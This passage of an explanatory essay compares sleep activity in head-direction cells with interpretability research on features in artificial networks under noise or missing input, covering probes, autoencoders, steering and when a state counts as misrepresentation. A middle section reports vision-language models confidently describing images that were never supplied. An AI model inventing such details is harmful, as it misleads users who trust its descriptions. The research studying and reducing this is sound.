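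As Ramstead and colleagues explain, structural theorists also hold that a representation can be used for offline navigation, as when someone plans a walk with a map at the kitchen table. The ring meets this criterion more clearly in REM sleep than in darkness, where the head's movements still drive the bump of activity.

But the ring can be active during sleep without the brain using that activity. The bump in a laptop simulation of a ring attractor is also independent of any head, and it represents nothing. A structural theorist has to show that the order of the ring's states guides some further process during sleep. The best candidate is the grid sweeps that follow the direction signal. Facchin's further condition, that the system can detect its errors, is harder to meet, particularly if sleep does mute error correction. But the animal could test a simulated route later by trying it.

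Theories that equate representation with information imply instead that the bump in REM sleep represents turn commands and eye movements, because it carries some information about them but almost none about the present heading. Baker and colleagues note that these theories fit imagination poorly, since it is unclear what things in the world an imagined scene would carry information about.

The simulation reading explains the coordination between turn commands, heading and position better than the false-report reading does, and the evidence for it is stronger for turns than for absolute directions. Its main weakness is that no one has yet shown a benefit that depends on the angle. Without one, we can't rule out that the activity is upkeep, or that connected circuits merely run together while the animal sleeps.

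### Non-REM sleep needs a separate judgement

In non-REM sleep, a state near the tip of the cone has no bump, so even if it decodes to 200°, it is neither a false heading nor a simulated one. A bump is present nearer the rim, and there we can again ask what it might represent.

We can't judge whether sleep activity has content by assuming that people dream only in REM sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people report dreaming after about 82% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% from non-REM sleep. *Minimal selves, dreaming minds, and sleeping bodies* adds that rich mental activity occurs in every stage of sleep and is sometimes indistinguishable from a REM dream.

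Non-REM activity has a more obvious possible target, a journey the animal has already made. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes an experiment by Wilson and McNaughton, who recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time while rats slept, foraged on a platform, and slept again. Pairs of cells whose activity was correlated during foraging tended to be correlated in the sleep that followed. If such activity replays a particular run, we can check it against that run for errors.

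Pairs of head-direction cells can't provide similar evidence, because their relative angles don't depend on what the animal has done. To link the ring to a past journey, researchers would have to find that journey's sequence of directions in the sleep activity. They would also need to define "replay". *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* notes that the word has been used for everything from correlated pairs of cells to precise sequences.

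The hippocampus is a plausible consumer of the signal. The stable directions before ripples seem to be a specific contribution of the head-direction cells, since Viejo and Peyrache found that other cells in the anterior thalamus were related to the hippocampus in varied ways. If the bump settles at 200° before the hippocampus replays a run towards 200°, the hippocampus is probably using the angle. If the two directions are unrelated, only the signal's timing may matter, and the activity would be closer to upkeep.

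Activity related to direction in non-REM sleep can affect memory in people. Schreiner, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Spindle-locked ripples mediate memory reactivation during human NREM sleep*, had 25 volunteers turn their heads towards pictures on screens 30° or 60° to either side. Each direction had its own sound. During an hour of non-REM sleep, the researchers played the sound for one direction on the left and the sound for one on the right. About a second after each sound, a classifier trained on waking recall could identify from electrical activity at the scalp, at better than chance, which side the sound stood for.

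The sounds also made the volunteers' memory worse. Recall of the directions fell from 57% to 50% for pictures linked to the sounds played during sleep, and from 59% to 55% for the others. Ten epilepsy patients showed a similar pattern. Scalp recordings can't show whether head-direction cells took part, and the memories concerned which way to turn for a picture, not a continuous compass reading. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can intervene during sleep and measure an effect on directional memory after waking.

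### Experiments that could separate the readings

The most direct test would be to shift the bump during REM sleep and see whether the mouse later goes the wrong way. If researchers shifted the bump by 90° and woke the mouse at once in darkness, it would probably set off in the wrong direction. But this could happen even if the sleeping state had no content, because the ring would still hold the new angle when the mouse woke, and the waking brain would then start using it.

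The researchers should therefore let the mouse wake with its usual landmarks in view, wait for the bump to realign, and only then test it in darkness. Suppose they teach the mouse before it sleeps that food lies at 200° from its nest. During REM sleep, they shift the bump by 90° whenever the grid cells' activity matches the route from the nest to the food. If the mouse later makes errors on that route but not on others it knows, the result supports the simulation reading. If the shift has no lasting effect, the result would count against this form of simulation, though perhaps not against simulations that leave no memory.

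Testing whether activity during REM sleep maintains the circuit that adds up turns would require two groups of mice. In one, researchers would prevent the bump from turning in REM sleep for several nights. In the other, they would let it turn normally but add 90° to its angle throughout. They would then measure how fast the bump drifts in darkness. If the activity maintains the circuit, drift should get faster in the first group but not in the second. The researchers would also have to check that they hadn't just disturbed the mice's sleep.

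A third experiment would test the false-report reading using mice with reduced paralysis in REM sleep. The mice would first learn that a certain sound means water at 290°. If the sound plays while the virtual heading is 200° and the head is at 30°, the shortest turn towards the water is 90° clockwise from the virtual heading but 100° counterclockwise from the real one. If the mouse turned clockwise, and turns also matched the virtual heading over many trials with different angles, this would suggest that the brain was treating the virtual heading as its current heading. Only the first movement would count, because the inner ear would sense real turns after that.

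Gently rotating the cage of a sleeping mouse could help test whether REM sleep suppresses correction. If the bump does not follow a rotation that it would follow when the mouse is awake, the inner ear's signals are not reaching it in the usual way. Since mice often sleep with their eyes partly open, researchers could also put a familiar landmark in view and see whether the bump moves towards the true heading.

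Shifting the bump is much easier in flies than in mice, and researchers have already done it in waking flies. Mouse head-direction cells are not laid out in a ring, so researchers would have to stimulate many individually chosen cells or shift the bump through the inputs that turn it. A fly experiment could show whether shifting the bump during sleep affects later navigation, but the result might not apply to REM sleep in mammals.

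## What artificial network features do when input is missing or unfamiliar

Many experiments that are hard to run on a sleeping mouse are easy to run on an artificial network. Researchers can remove its input completely, record every unit, set any unit to any value and restart it from the same state. They usually look for features, which are structures in the network's activity that seem to stand for something, such as dogs or the language of a text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for the structure inside the network and for the thing it stands for. Here it means the structure, which is usually a direction in the space of the network's activations.

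### How researchers find features

A linear probe finds a direction from labelled examples. To find one for dogs, a researcher records a layer's activations h for images with and without dogs, then fits the weights w and the constant b in

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

so that p is close to 1 for the dog images and close to 0 for the others. The direction is w. Like a heading decoder, the probe returns a value whatever the input.

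A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a large stock of directions dᵢ, using few of them at a time:

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b

Each fᵢ is zero or positive and gives the strength of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The features depend partly on the researchers' settings. As Williams and colleagues note, one autoencoder may split into several features what another treats as one.

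Neither method shows that the network uses the direction. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing the output. They can remove a feature (ablation), copy in activations from another run (patching) or add a multiple of the feature's direction (steering). Steering corresponds to rotating a fly's activity bump and seeing whether the fly turns.

Researchers usually fit these tools on ordinary text or photographs, so a strange reading on noise may come from either the network or the tool.

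### A heading network running on noise

Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the closest artificial counterpart of ring activity during sleep in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*. They trained a recurrent network of 128 units to track a simulated animal's heading. The network received only turning speed as input and had to produce the activity of 512 simulated head-direction cells while noise was added to its units at every step. After training, they set the turning input to zero, doubled the variance of the noise and let the network run.

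Plotted in the two dimensions that captured most of the variation during tracking, the noise-driven states formed much the same ring as before, and the decoded headings had a similar distribution. Krishna and colleagues show this match in plots but do not quantify it.

They did not build the ring into the connections. It emerged in training, and their mathematical analysis suggests why it outlasts the input. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change in the network's state r during a time step Δt is

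Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + (update for the sensed turn) + noise

Here p(r) is how common each state is during tracking, σ² sets the noise strength, and the gradient ∇log p(r) points towards more common states. The first term therefore corrects for noise. Without turning input, the middle term disappears but the correction continues.

Suppose the network's distance from the ring is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is also the size of the noise each unit receives per step during training on the heading task. At a distance of 0.2 outside the ring, the gradient is −0.2/0.1² = −20. Multiplying this by the noise variance per step, 0.01, gives a correction of −0.2, which returns the state to the ring. If all headings were equally common in training, the gradient along the ring is zero, so the heading wanders, as it does in a ring attractor.

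If some states were more common, the gradient should pull the network towards them. Krishna and colleagues tested this with networks that tracked position instead of heading. When the simulated animal had kept to a circular band in the middle of its enclosure during training, the noise-driven networks produced positions in that band. These networks had been trained with noise, and others trained without it produced erratic paths when the researchers added noise afterwards.

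The activity therefore reflects what the network learned, but it need not replay any particular journey. The analysis predicts how often each state occurs, but not the order of the states. When the heading network was trained with mostly counterclockwise turns and then ran on noise, it partly kept its counterclockwise tendency, but its heading also reversed direction.

Whether the decoded heading is wrong depends on what the zero input stands for. If it stands for a simulated head holding still, the network should hold its heading, and any wandering is an error, as in darkness. If there is no simulated head, there is no true heading to compare with the decoded one, so it is neither right nor wrong. The network's activity would be the same in both cases, and the output layer would still convert the ring's state into head-direction activity as it did in training.

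Krishna and colleagues point out that activity like this could be a by-product of learning a task in the presence of noise, which is another reason not to treat the REM ring by itself as evidence of simulation. But the networks don't explain what moves activity around the ring during sleep. Noise in individual units was enough to move the networks' heading, whereas in the SPUD study's model, such noise moved the bump far too slowly.

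Noise-driven networks can also combine familiar states in new ways. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, trained networks to track position, then ran the networks without input and changed their dynamics. One change was to add adaptation, a negative feedback that pushes activity away from states where it would otherwise settle. In a simulated T-maze and a triangular track, every training path covered two regions, its start and its end. With adaptation, some noise-driven paths visited three or more regions.

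The other change was momentum, which adds the recent change in a network's activity to its next input. With momentum, paths reached their endpoints in up to 30% less time than the training paths. However, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues had periodically hidden the velocity signal during training, so missing input was not entirely new to these networks.

### Elephants in noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. One was the image-processing half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They gave it 1.3 million images of random noise and trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's activations. To find out what the resulting features responded to, they ran 50,000 photographs through CLIP and picked out the 16 that most activated each feature in a random sample.

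Many features responded to one kind of thing. In the ninth of CLIP's twelve layers, one responded to snow-covered scenes and another to bookshelves. In the last layer, separate features responded to elephants, cat faces and jack-o'-lanterns. Suresh and colleagues called a feature interpretable if the labels of its 16 photographs had an average similarity above 0.75, where 1 means identical. Some interpretable features also passed a steering test, in which adding the feature's direction to the activations for 32 unrelated images changed CLIP's top label to the feature's label for every image.

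CLIP's features are still active when the image is pure noise. If one that means *elephant* is active, it is wrong, because the input is an image with no elephant in it. But the label "elephant" comes from the photographs that activate the feature most strongly, and a random direction might also respond most strongly to one kind of photograph. Comparing the noise features with random directions would show how much of their meaning is due to chance.

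The features also depended partly on the autoencoder. When Suresh and colleagues trained two sets of autoencoders on noise, each from a different random starting point, the sets shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, only 14% in layers five and six, and about 25% in later layers. The steering test shows that CLIP's output can follow these directions when researchers add them strongly, but not that their weaker, spontaneous activity determines how CLIP labels a noise image.

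### Questions about a missing image

Vision-language models answer questions about images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models 200 questions about images but supplied no images. The questions covered 20 categories, from medicine to street scenes. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all current in late 2025. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage.

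The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without providing the image. Across all the responses, diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, so the invented details were not simply typical ones.

Mirages can also be correct. On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions (44%) correctly without the images, compared with 61.5% with them. Its score without the images fell on this test and two others when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it answers as if an image were present, but they did not examine its internal activity. The request to guess might also have changed how the model approached the text.

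Ordinary training does little to prevent mirages, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain. A model that ignores images does worse in training only to the extent that images carry information the question doesn't:

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H measures uncertainty. If the answer to a question is "yes" 90% of the time and the image always settles it, ignoring the image adds only 0.47 bits to the loss, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Training also never penalises answering without a matching image, because it always supplies one.

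Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) p(image | question)

Suppose the question is "What colour is the bus?" and the bus in the training images was red 60% of the time, yellow 30% and blue 10%. A model that averaged over those images would give "red" a probability of 60%, but so would a model that had only learned how often each answer follows the question. We can't tell from the answer alone whether a feature for a red bus is active without a bus, or whether the features for visual content are inactive and the answer comes from the text.

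Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that both happen. They call the first kind of mirage a spurious image and the second a textual bias. To look for signs of mirages inside two models, they labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer with and without the image, and not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't tell. They paired lightly reworded versions of the same question that led to different labels, so that a probe could not rely on the topic.

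Linear probes trained on these pairs were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored 45% to 67%, and in one comparison the probe beat it by barely a percentage point. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image scored 71% to 97%, but the labels came from comparing the same two conditions, which may account for part of that accuracy.

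The ordinary probes used activations recorded with the image present, so their results suggest that a model's internal activity reflects how much it relies on an image, but they don't show which features are active when the image is missing. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis, inferred mainly from differences between benchmarks.

If there is no image, there is nothing for a red-bus feature to represent correctly or incorrectly, even though the model's statement that the image shows a red bus is false. But if someone tried to upload a photograph and the upload failed, the model's answer could be true or false of that photograph.

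### Blank and mismatched images

A model given a blank or unrelated image has an input it can be wrong about. In *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), 14 vision-language models produced mirages on 57% to 75% of the test samples that lacked relevant visual evidence. Miah and colleagues added an external check that used CLIP to compare the question with the image and withheld the answer if they didn't match. The check alone reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%. This is like flagging a decoded heading when there is no bump, because the check blocks the output without changing the network that produced it.

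Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline to answer when the image was all black, a different image of the right kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray), or an image from another field. In 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate for these inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. An AI judge decided which answers were mirages, but human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of a sample of the answers it flagged, so the true rates are probably lower.

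The table compares results for the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on different sets of examples. The first three columns of figures give the mirage rate for each kind of input, and the last gives the share of valid images on which the model failed to answer.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid image declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
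| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training on valid and black images eliminated mirages for black images, but the rate for wrong images was still 92%. The model had apparently learned to recognise black images rather than missing evidence in general. Wrong images from the same field remained the hardest, probably because detecting them depends on the image's content and not just its type.

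The improvement carried over to new fields. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of their ten fields out of training and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9%, close to the 8.5% they obtained by training on every field. The main drawback was that the trained models also declined valid images, with the share ranging from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of the same full method.

### Probes and autoencoders on unfamiliar data

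A tool fitted on ordinary data may give a false reading of an unfamiliar state, just as a heading decoder can when the activity leaves the ring. Suresh and colleagues partially tested this by training autoencoders on ordinary photographs and text, then applying them to scrambled versions. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, shuffling the words of a text raised the average number of active features in layer nine from 68 to 149. Shuffling blocks of 30 words, which keeps most sentences intact, raised it only to 71.

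In CLIP, shuffling small squares of each photograph had its largest effect in layer six, where the number of active features rose by only 4%, from 966 to 1,004. The increase for the shuffled text was more than 100%.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the models impose more concepts on input with less structure. The extra features could also arise because scrambled input produces activations that don't line up with the autoencoder's directions, so the autoencoder needs more features to rebuild each activation. If an autoencoder has learned one direction pointing north and another pointing east, it needs one feature to rebuild an activation that points north but two for one that points north-east, even if the network itself has a single north-east feature. The layer-nine autoencoder already left 19% of the variation unexplained on ordinary text. If that share rose sharply on shuffled text,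 the autoencoder would be a likely source of some of the extra features.

The number of active features only weakly predicts CLIP's errors. Suresh and colleagues used the layer-six count to predict whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled photograph, the prediction ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, and about 61% when the photographs were scrambled, compared with 50% by chance. CLIP made more mistakes on scrambled photographs, but those mistakes were no easier to predict. So a large number of active features is weak evidence that any of them is wrong.

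Probes can also fail on new data if they have learned the wrong cue. When Ben-Levi and colleagues used all their labelled answers instead of matched pairs, the score of a classifier that used only words rose to between 67% and 82%. A probe trained on those answers could score well by relying on wording, and might then fail on questions where wording no longer predicted the label.

They also tested whether probes trained on questions that seem to need an image worked on questions that a person could answer from the text, and vice versa. Probes trained on the text-only questions were right 60% of the time on those questions and 61% on the image questions. Probes trained on the image questions were right 58% of the time on both. Accuracy did not fall on the unfamiliar kind, but it was so close to chance that it could not have fallen much. Neither this test nor the scrambling experiment shows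 how much accuracy a good probe or autoencoder would lose on unfamiliar input.

### States the network may never reach by itself

Steering can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose inputs only produce states on a ring of radius 1, with north at (0, 1) and east at (1, 0). If the network is at north and a researcher tries to move it to east by adding a multiple of the east direction, any nonzero multiple moves it off the ring.

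| Amount added | New state | Decoded angle | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0° | 1.0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 45° | 1.4 |
| 5 | (5, 1) | 79° | 5.1 |

Adding more brings the decoded angle closer to east but takes the state far outside the ring. Rotating the state by 90° would reach east without leaving the ring. The fly experiments were closer to a rotation.

Suresh and colleagues' steering test resembles the additions in the table. They tried a range of strengths and chose one for each feature. The feature was active but wrong, because the images had not originally activated it, and the output changed to match it. But the test doesn't establish whether CLIP ever reaches such states with real images. If it doesn't, the result shows how later layers respond to an artificially strong signal, which may differ from how they respond to the feature at its usual strength. Researchers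 could check by measuring how far each steered state lies from the nearest state produced by a real image, and by repeating the test at strengths that occur naturally.

Suresh and colleagues asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model, to summarise 1,006 articles, and used another model to score each summary from 0 to 1 for content that the article didn't support. The features active while Gemma processed an article accounted for about 27% of the variation in these scores. When the researchers set the ten most predictive of 16,384 features to zero, the average score in the 252 worst cases fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

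This suggests that the output partly depends on those features. But to remove them, Suresh and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which differs somewhat from the original even when no feature is removed. They also measured the drop in scores on summaries chosen because they scored high, and almost any disturbance might lower the average for such a group. A fairer comparison would include rebuilding the same activations with nothing removed, and then with ten other features removed. If the scores fell just as far, the ten chosen features would not be responsible for the drop.

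## Deciding what a feature represents in those conditions

When CLIP's elephant feature is active on an image of pure noise, it might be misrepresenting the image or representing nothing. Philosophers have proposed conditions that could distinguish these cases, and researchers can test most of them inside a network.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information to perform its task. It must also be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input that belongs to the task.

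A probe can test for information. The information that activations h share with a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum of shared information. If Z is the day of the week and all seven days are equally common, H(Z) is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.30 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 2.51 bits about the day.

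Harding proposes testing for use with an intervention called "ablate". It changes the activations to reduce probes' confidence about the property, without changing the results of probes for other properties. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

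The test for error is called "correct". Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. Activations that carry no information about nouns and verbs can't misrepresent a word's part of speech.

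Harding defines these conditions for the inputs that make up a task. An image of noise may not belong to any task the network performs, in which case the conditions don't apply to it. Harding also notes that, under some teleosemantic theories, a state doesn't count as a misrepresentation when the fault lies in unusual surroundings rather than in the system.

### Does the possibility of error determine content?

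*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three conditions as its definition of a representation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the possibility of error differs in kind from the other two. Information and use help to determine what a state represents. The possibility of error is a test that a theory of content has to pass, and doesn't determine what any particular state represents.

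Suppose a feature might represent either the day an event happens or the day the text names. Either content can be false, so the possibility of error seems to give us no reason to choose one over the other. It only rules out theories that make error impossible, such as the theory that a state means whatever causes it. Harding might mostly agree, since the paper presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete one.

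*Representation in large language models* (2025) goes further and drops the condition. Its example is a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, so a mostly inaccurate representation can lead to success. The map still meets Harding's condition that it can be wrong, because it is wrong about the side streets. The example is more of a problem for the "correct" test. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve the highway driver's journey, so the test would not detect the map's errors. A failed "correct" test is therefore weak evidence that a state is accurate, unless the task depends on the property in question.

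### Error as departure from a simpler algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, approach error through the algorithm a network carries out. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm uses the variable B₁ for whether the shapes match and B₂ for whether the faces have the same expression. It answers "yes" when B₁ = B₂.

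The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that changes to either have matching effects:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a researcher's change to the network. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into a change to the algorithm. Running the changed network and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as running the algorithm with the change given by ω.

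Suppose the shapes match and both faces are smiling, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the answer is "yes". If a researcher sets B₂ to 0, the answer becomes "no". B₂ now misrepresents the faces, and this explains the wrong answer.

An error that nobody introduced is harder to identify. Ten expressions give 100 ordered pairs of faces. Suppose a network handles 99 of them correctly, but enters the state that normally goes with a match when given one pair that doesn't match. If B₂ means "the expressions match", the network has misrepresented that pair. But a rival algorithm could have a variable that means "the expressions match, or it is this pair". The rival fits the network perfectly, and under it the state is true. This is the disjunction problem again, and by the strict definition the network implements the rival.

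Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simple algorithm even though another fits better. Simpler algorithms may predict more, and a larger system might treat the odd answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. They think we couldn't say that an intermediate state was wrong without some such reason.

A perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions and with no limit on how complicated the translation may be, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for it. So they look at performance on new inputs. A child who has learned the simple algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces. If she can't, they would conclude that her B₂ represents sameness only within a limited domain.

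When a network fails on unfamiliar input, its state may have a narrower content than we assumed rather than being false. For the odd pair of faces, researchers could show the network many new pictures of the same two expressions. If it usually tells them apart, the original failure was probably an isolated error. If it always confuses a smirk with a smile, B₂ may represent a coarser kind of sameness than we assumed.

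### Training or prediction as the standard

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, looks to training for the standard of correctness. Its example is an image network with a vector for horses that is sometimes active for a cow at night. Methods based on correlation would give the vector the content "horse, or cow at night", so it would be correct in both cases. The dialogue replies with Millikan's argument that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is how hearts helped past animals survive. Likewise, if training shaped the vector to be active when horses are present, it represents horses and is wrong about the cow. Researchers would then have to study what training rewarded as well as what the finished network does.

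A reader's comment below the dialogue objects that the past may not determine what a feature represents. If none of an animal's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against mistaking one for a horse. Training can have the same gap, but we can check the training data for it. If the training images include 50 cows at night labelled "cow", training penalised the mistake, so the vector is wrong by that standard. If there are no such images, training doesn't determine whether the response is a mistake. If someone had labelled all 50 "horse", training would have rewarded the disjunctive response, and the standard would count it as correct, which few people would want.

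According to another comment, we should instead identify misrepresentation by the bad predictions it leads to. Suppose the horse vector is active, and the network predicts what a torch would reveal about the animal. If it predicts brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the vector means. If it confidently predicts a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the network was wrong. On this view, we don't need to know how the vector came about.

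Using predictions to decide what a state represents is easier to test, and it works in cases that training doesn't settle. However, an expectation of brown fur is itself an internal state whose content we have to establish, and we face the same problem with each further state until we reach an output that we can compare with what actually happens. Predictions also can't settle what a state represents when nothing later depends on it. The two standards work better together, because training helps explain why the vector is about horses, and predictions show when the network treats a particular cow as a horse.

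Language models add a complication because their basic training rewards predicting the next word. One speaker in the dialogue points out that a model that writes "Santa exists" may be predicting text well and be wrong only by our standards. Similarly, if most writers got a date wrong, a model that repeated their mistake would predict the text correctly but give the wrong date. We therefore have to specify whether we are testing the model's accuracy about text or about the world.

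### A procedure taken from the compass

The work on head-direction cells suggests an order in which to ask these questions about a feature:

1. Fix the content on normal inputs. Compass researchers fit their decoders in the light, with a landmark in view. For a feature, the inputs should include some on which rival contents disagree.
2. Check that the state lies where researchers fitted the reading tool. In non-REM sleep, much of the activity lies inside the ring, where a decoder's angle can mislead.
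3. Read the strength of the state as well as its direction. A heading decoder returns an angle even for silent cells.
4. Change the state and see whether later computation follows, as researchers did when they rotated the fly's bump.
5. Find out whether the system applies the state to its present input. A rat homing in the dark seems to apply the bump to its actual heading, while a sleeping animal may apply it to an imagined scene, or to nothing.
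6. Choose a verdict.

If the system applies the state to its present input, the state is true if the two agree and false if they disagree. If the system uses the state for an imagined or supposed scene, the state is simulated. If there is no state of the relevant kind, or nothing uses it, the verdict is empty, which includes sleep activity that merely keeps a circuit in working order. If the evidence can't separate these options, the verdict is undetermined.

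Following the steps in this order saves effort and prevents some mistakes, because there is no point in calculating how wrong a reading is before we know that it is a reading of anything. The later steps are still necessary, because a strong state in the normal range might belong to a supposition.

### A feature for days of the week

Some language models represent weekdays in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the seven days cluster at the corners of a heptagon. In the model Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. The feature below and its numbers are invented.

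If Monday is at 0° and each later day is 51.4° further round, then Tuesday is at 51°, Thursday at 154° and Friday at 206°. A tool reads two coordinates, x and y, from the model's activations. The angle of the point (x, y) gives the day, and its distance from the centre, √(x² + y²), gives the strength.

Researchers fit the tool on 7,000 sentences about events whose day they know. In 700 of these, the reader has to work out the day, as in "The market is the day before Friday". The feature's angle is nearest to the event's day in 658 of the 700, so the feature probably represents the day of the event rather than the day named. Its strength is usually between 6 and 12 on new sentences of the same kind and below 2.5 on sentences unrelated to days. The researchers also measure the distance from each complete activation to the nearest one in the fitting data, which is usually below 5 on normal text.

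They then try three unusual inputs.

| | Misleading prompt | Story with no day | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | (4.9, 7.8) | (6.7, 0.9) | (−2.9, −1.1) |
| Angle and nearest day | 58°, Tuesday | 8°, Monday | 201°, Friday |
| Strength | 9.2 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Distance from fitting data | 3.9 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| Effect of rotating the state | "Thursday" rises from 7% to 81% | "Friday" rises from 4% to 66% | "Tuesday" rises from 12% to 13% |
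| Verdict | False | Simulated | Empty |

The misleading prompt is "The meeting was due on Tuesday, but Anna moved it two days later. The meeting is on". The right answer is Thursday, so the state is 96° off. It is strong and close to the fitting data, and rotating it to 154° makes the model answer correctly. After the rotation, the model still writes about Anna and the meeting, so the rotation seems to have changed little besides the day. Without the rotation, the model answers "Tuesday" when the researchers ask which day to book a train for, so it is applying the state to the actual meeting, and the state is false.

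The later computation uses the state as the day of the event, which is why the model recommends the wrong train. This is a reason not to avoid the verdict of misrepresentation by giving the feature the content "the day of the event, or the day named if someone has moved the event". If the prompt had been "Suppose the meeting were on Tuesday", the same angle and strength could have been part of a correct supposition. The researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking the model when the meeting really is.

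We shouldn't infer much from the gap between 58° and Tuesday's 51° either. The state might represent late Tuesday, or the surrounding words might have shifted it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) addresses this problem in real models. It takes excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and makes seven versions of each, changing only the weekday. If the context causes the shift, all seven versions should shift similarly.

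Text that mentions no day usually produces a weak state. For "The kettle boiled", the coordinates might be (−0.8, 0.9), which the tool reads as 132°, nearest to Thursday. The strength is only 1.2, so this reading doesn't count as a Thursday.

The story in the table differs because there is no actual day for the state to match. A user has asked for a story about a man who misses his train, and the model has so far written that he overslept and was late for the office. The text has not mentioned a day, but the state is strong and points to Monday. Rotating it to Friday makes the model set the story on a Friday. The state is therefore simulated, since it guides the writing without having an actual day to match. It could still be wrong within the story if an earlier sentence had implied that the office was about to close for the weekend.

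Suppose the user had instead asked which day a real train left, and supplied a report that gives only the time. If the same Monday state made the model answer "Monday", the model would be applying that state to a real event. The state could then be true or false of that train, even though the report doesn't give the day.

For random tokens, the tool's output is Friday, but the activation lies far outside the data used to fit the tool, and its strength falls between the two normal ranges. The model is also unlikely to name a day after random tokens, so the researchers add the words "The day is" before testing whether the model uses the state. Rotating the earlier state from Friday to Tuesday raises the probability of "Tuesday" by one percentage point, while random changes of the same size move it by up to two points. There is no sign that anything uses the state as a day, so the best verdict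 is that it is empty.

If the rotation had raised "Tuesday" from 12% to 40%, the verdict would have been undetermined. A later part of the model would be using the state, but the researchers wouldn't know whether it was using an existing representation of Friday or responding to a representation of Tuesday they had just inserted. They could try inputs that change gradually from ordinary sentences to random tokens, and see how far into that change the feature still behaves as it did in the fitting data.

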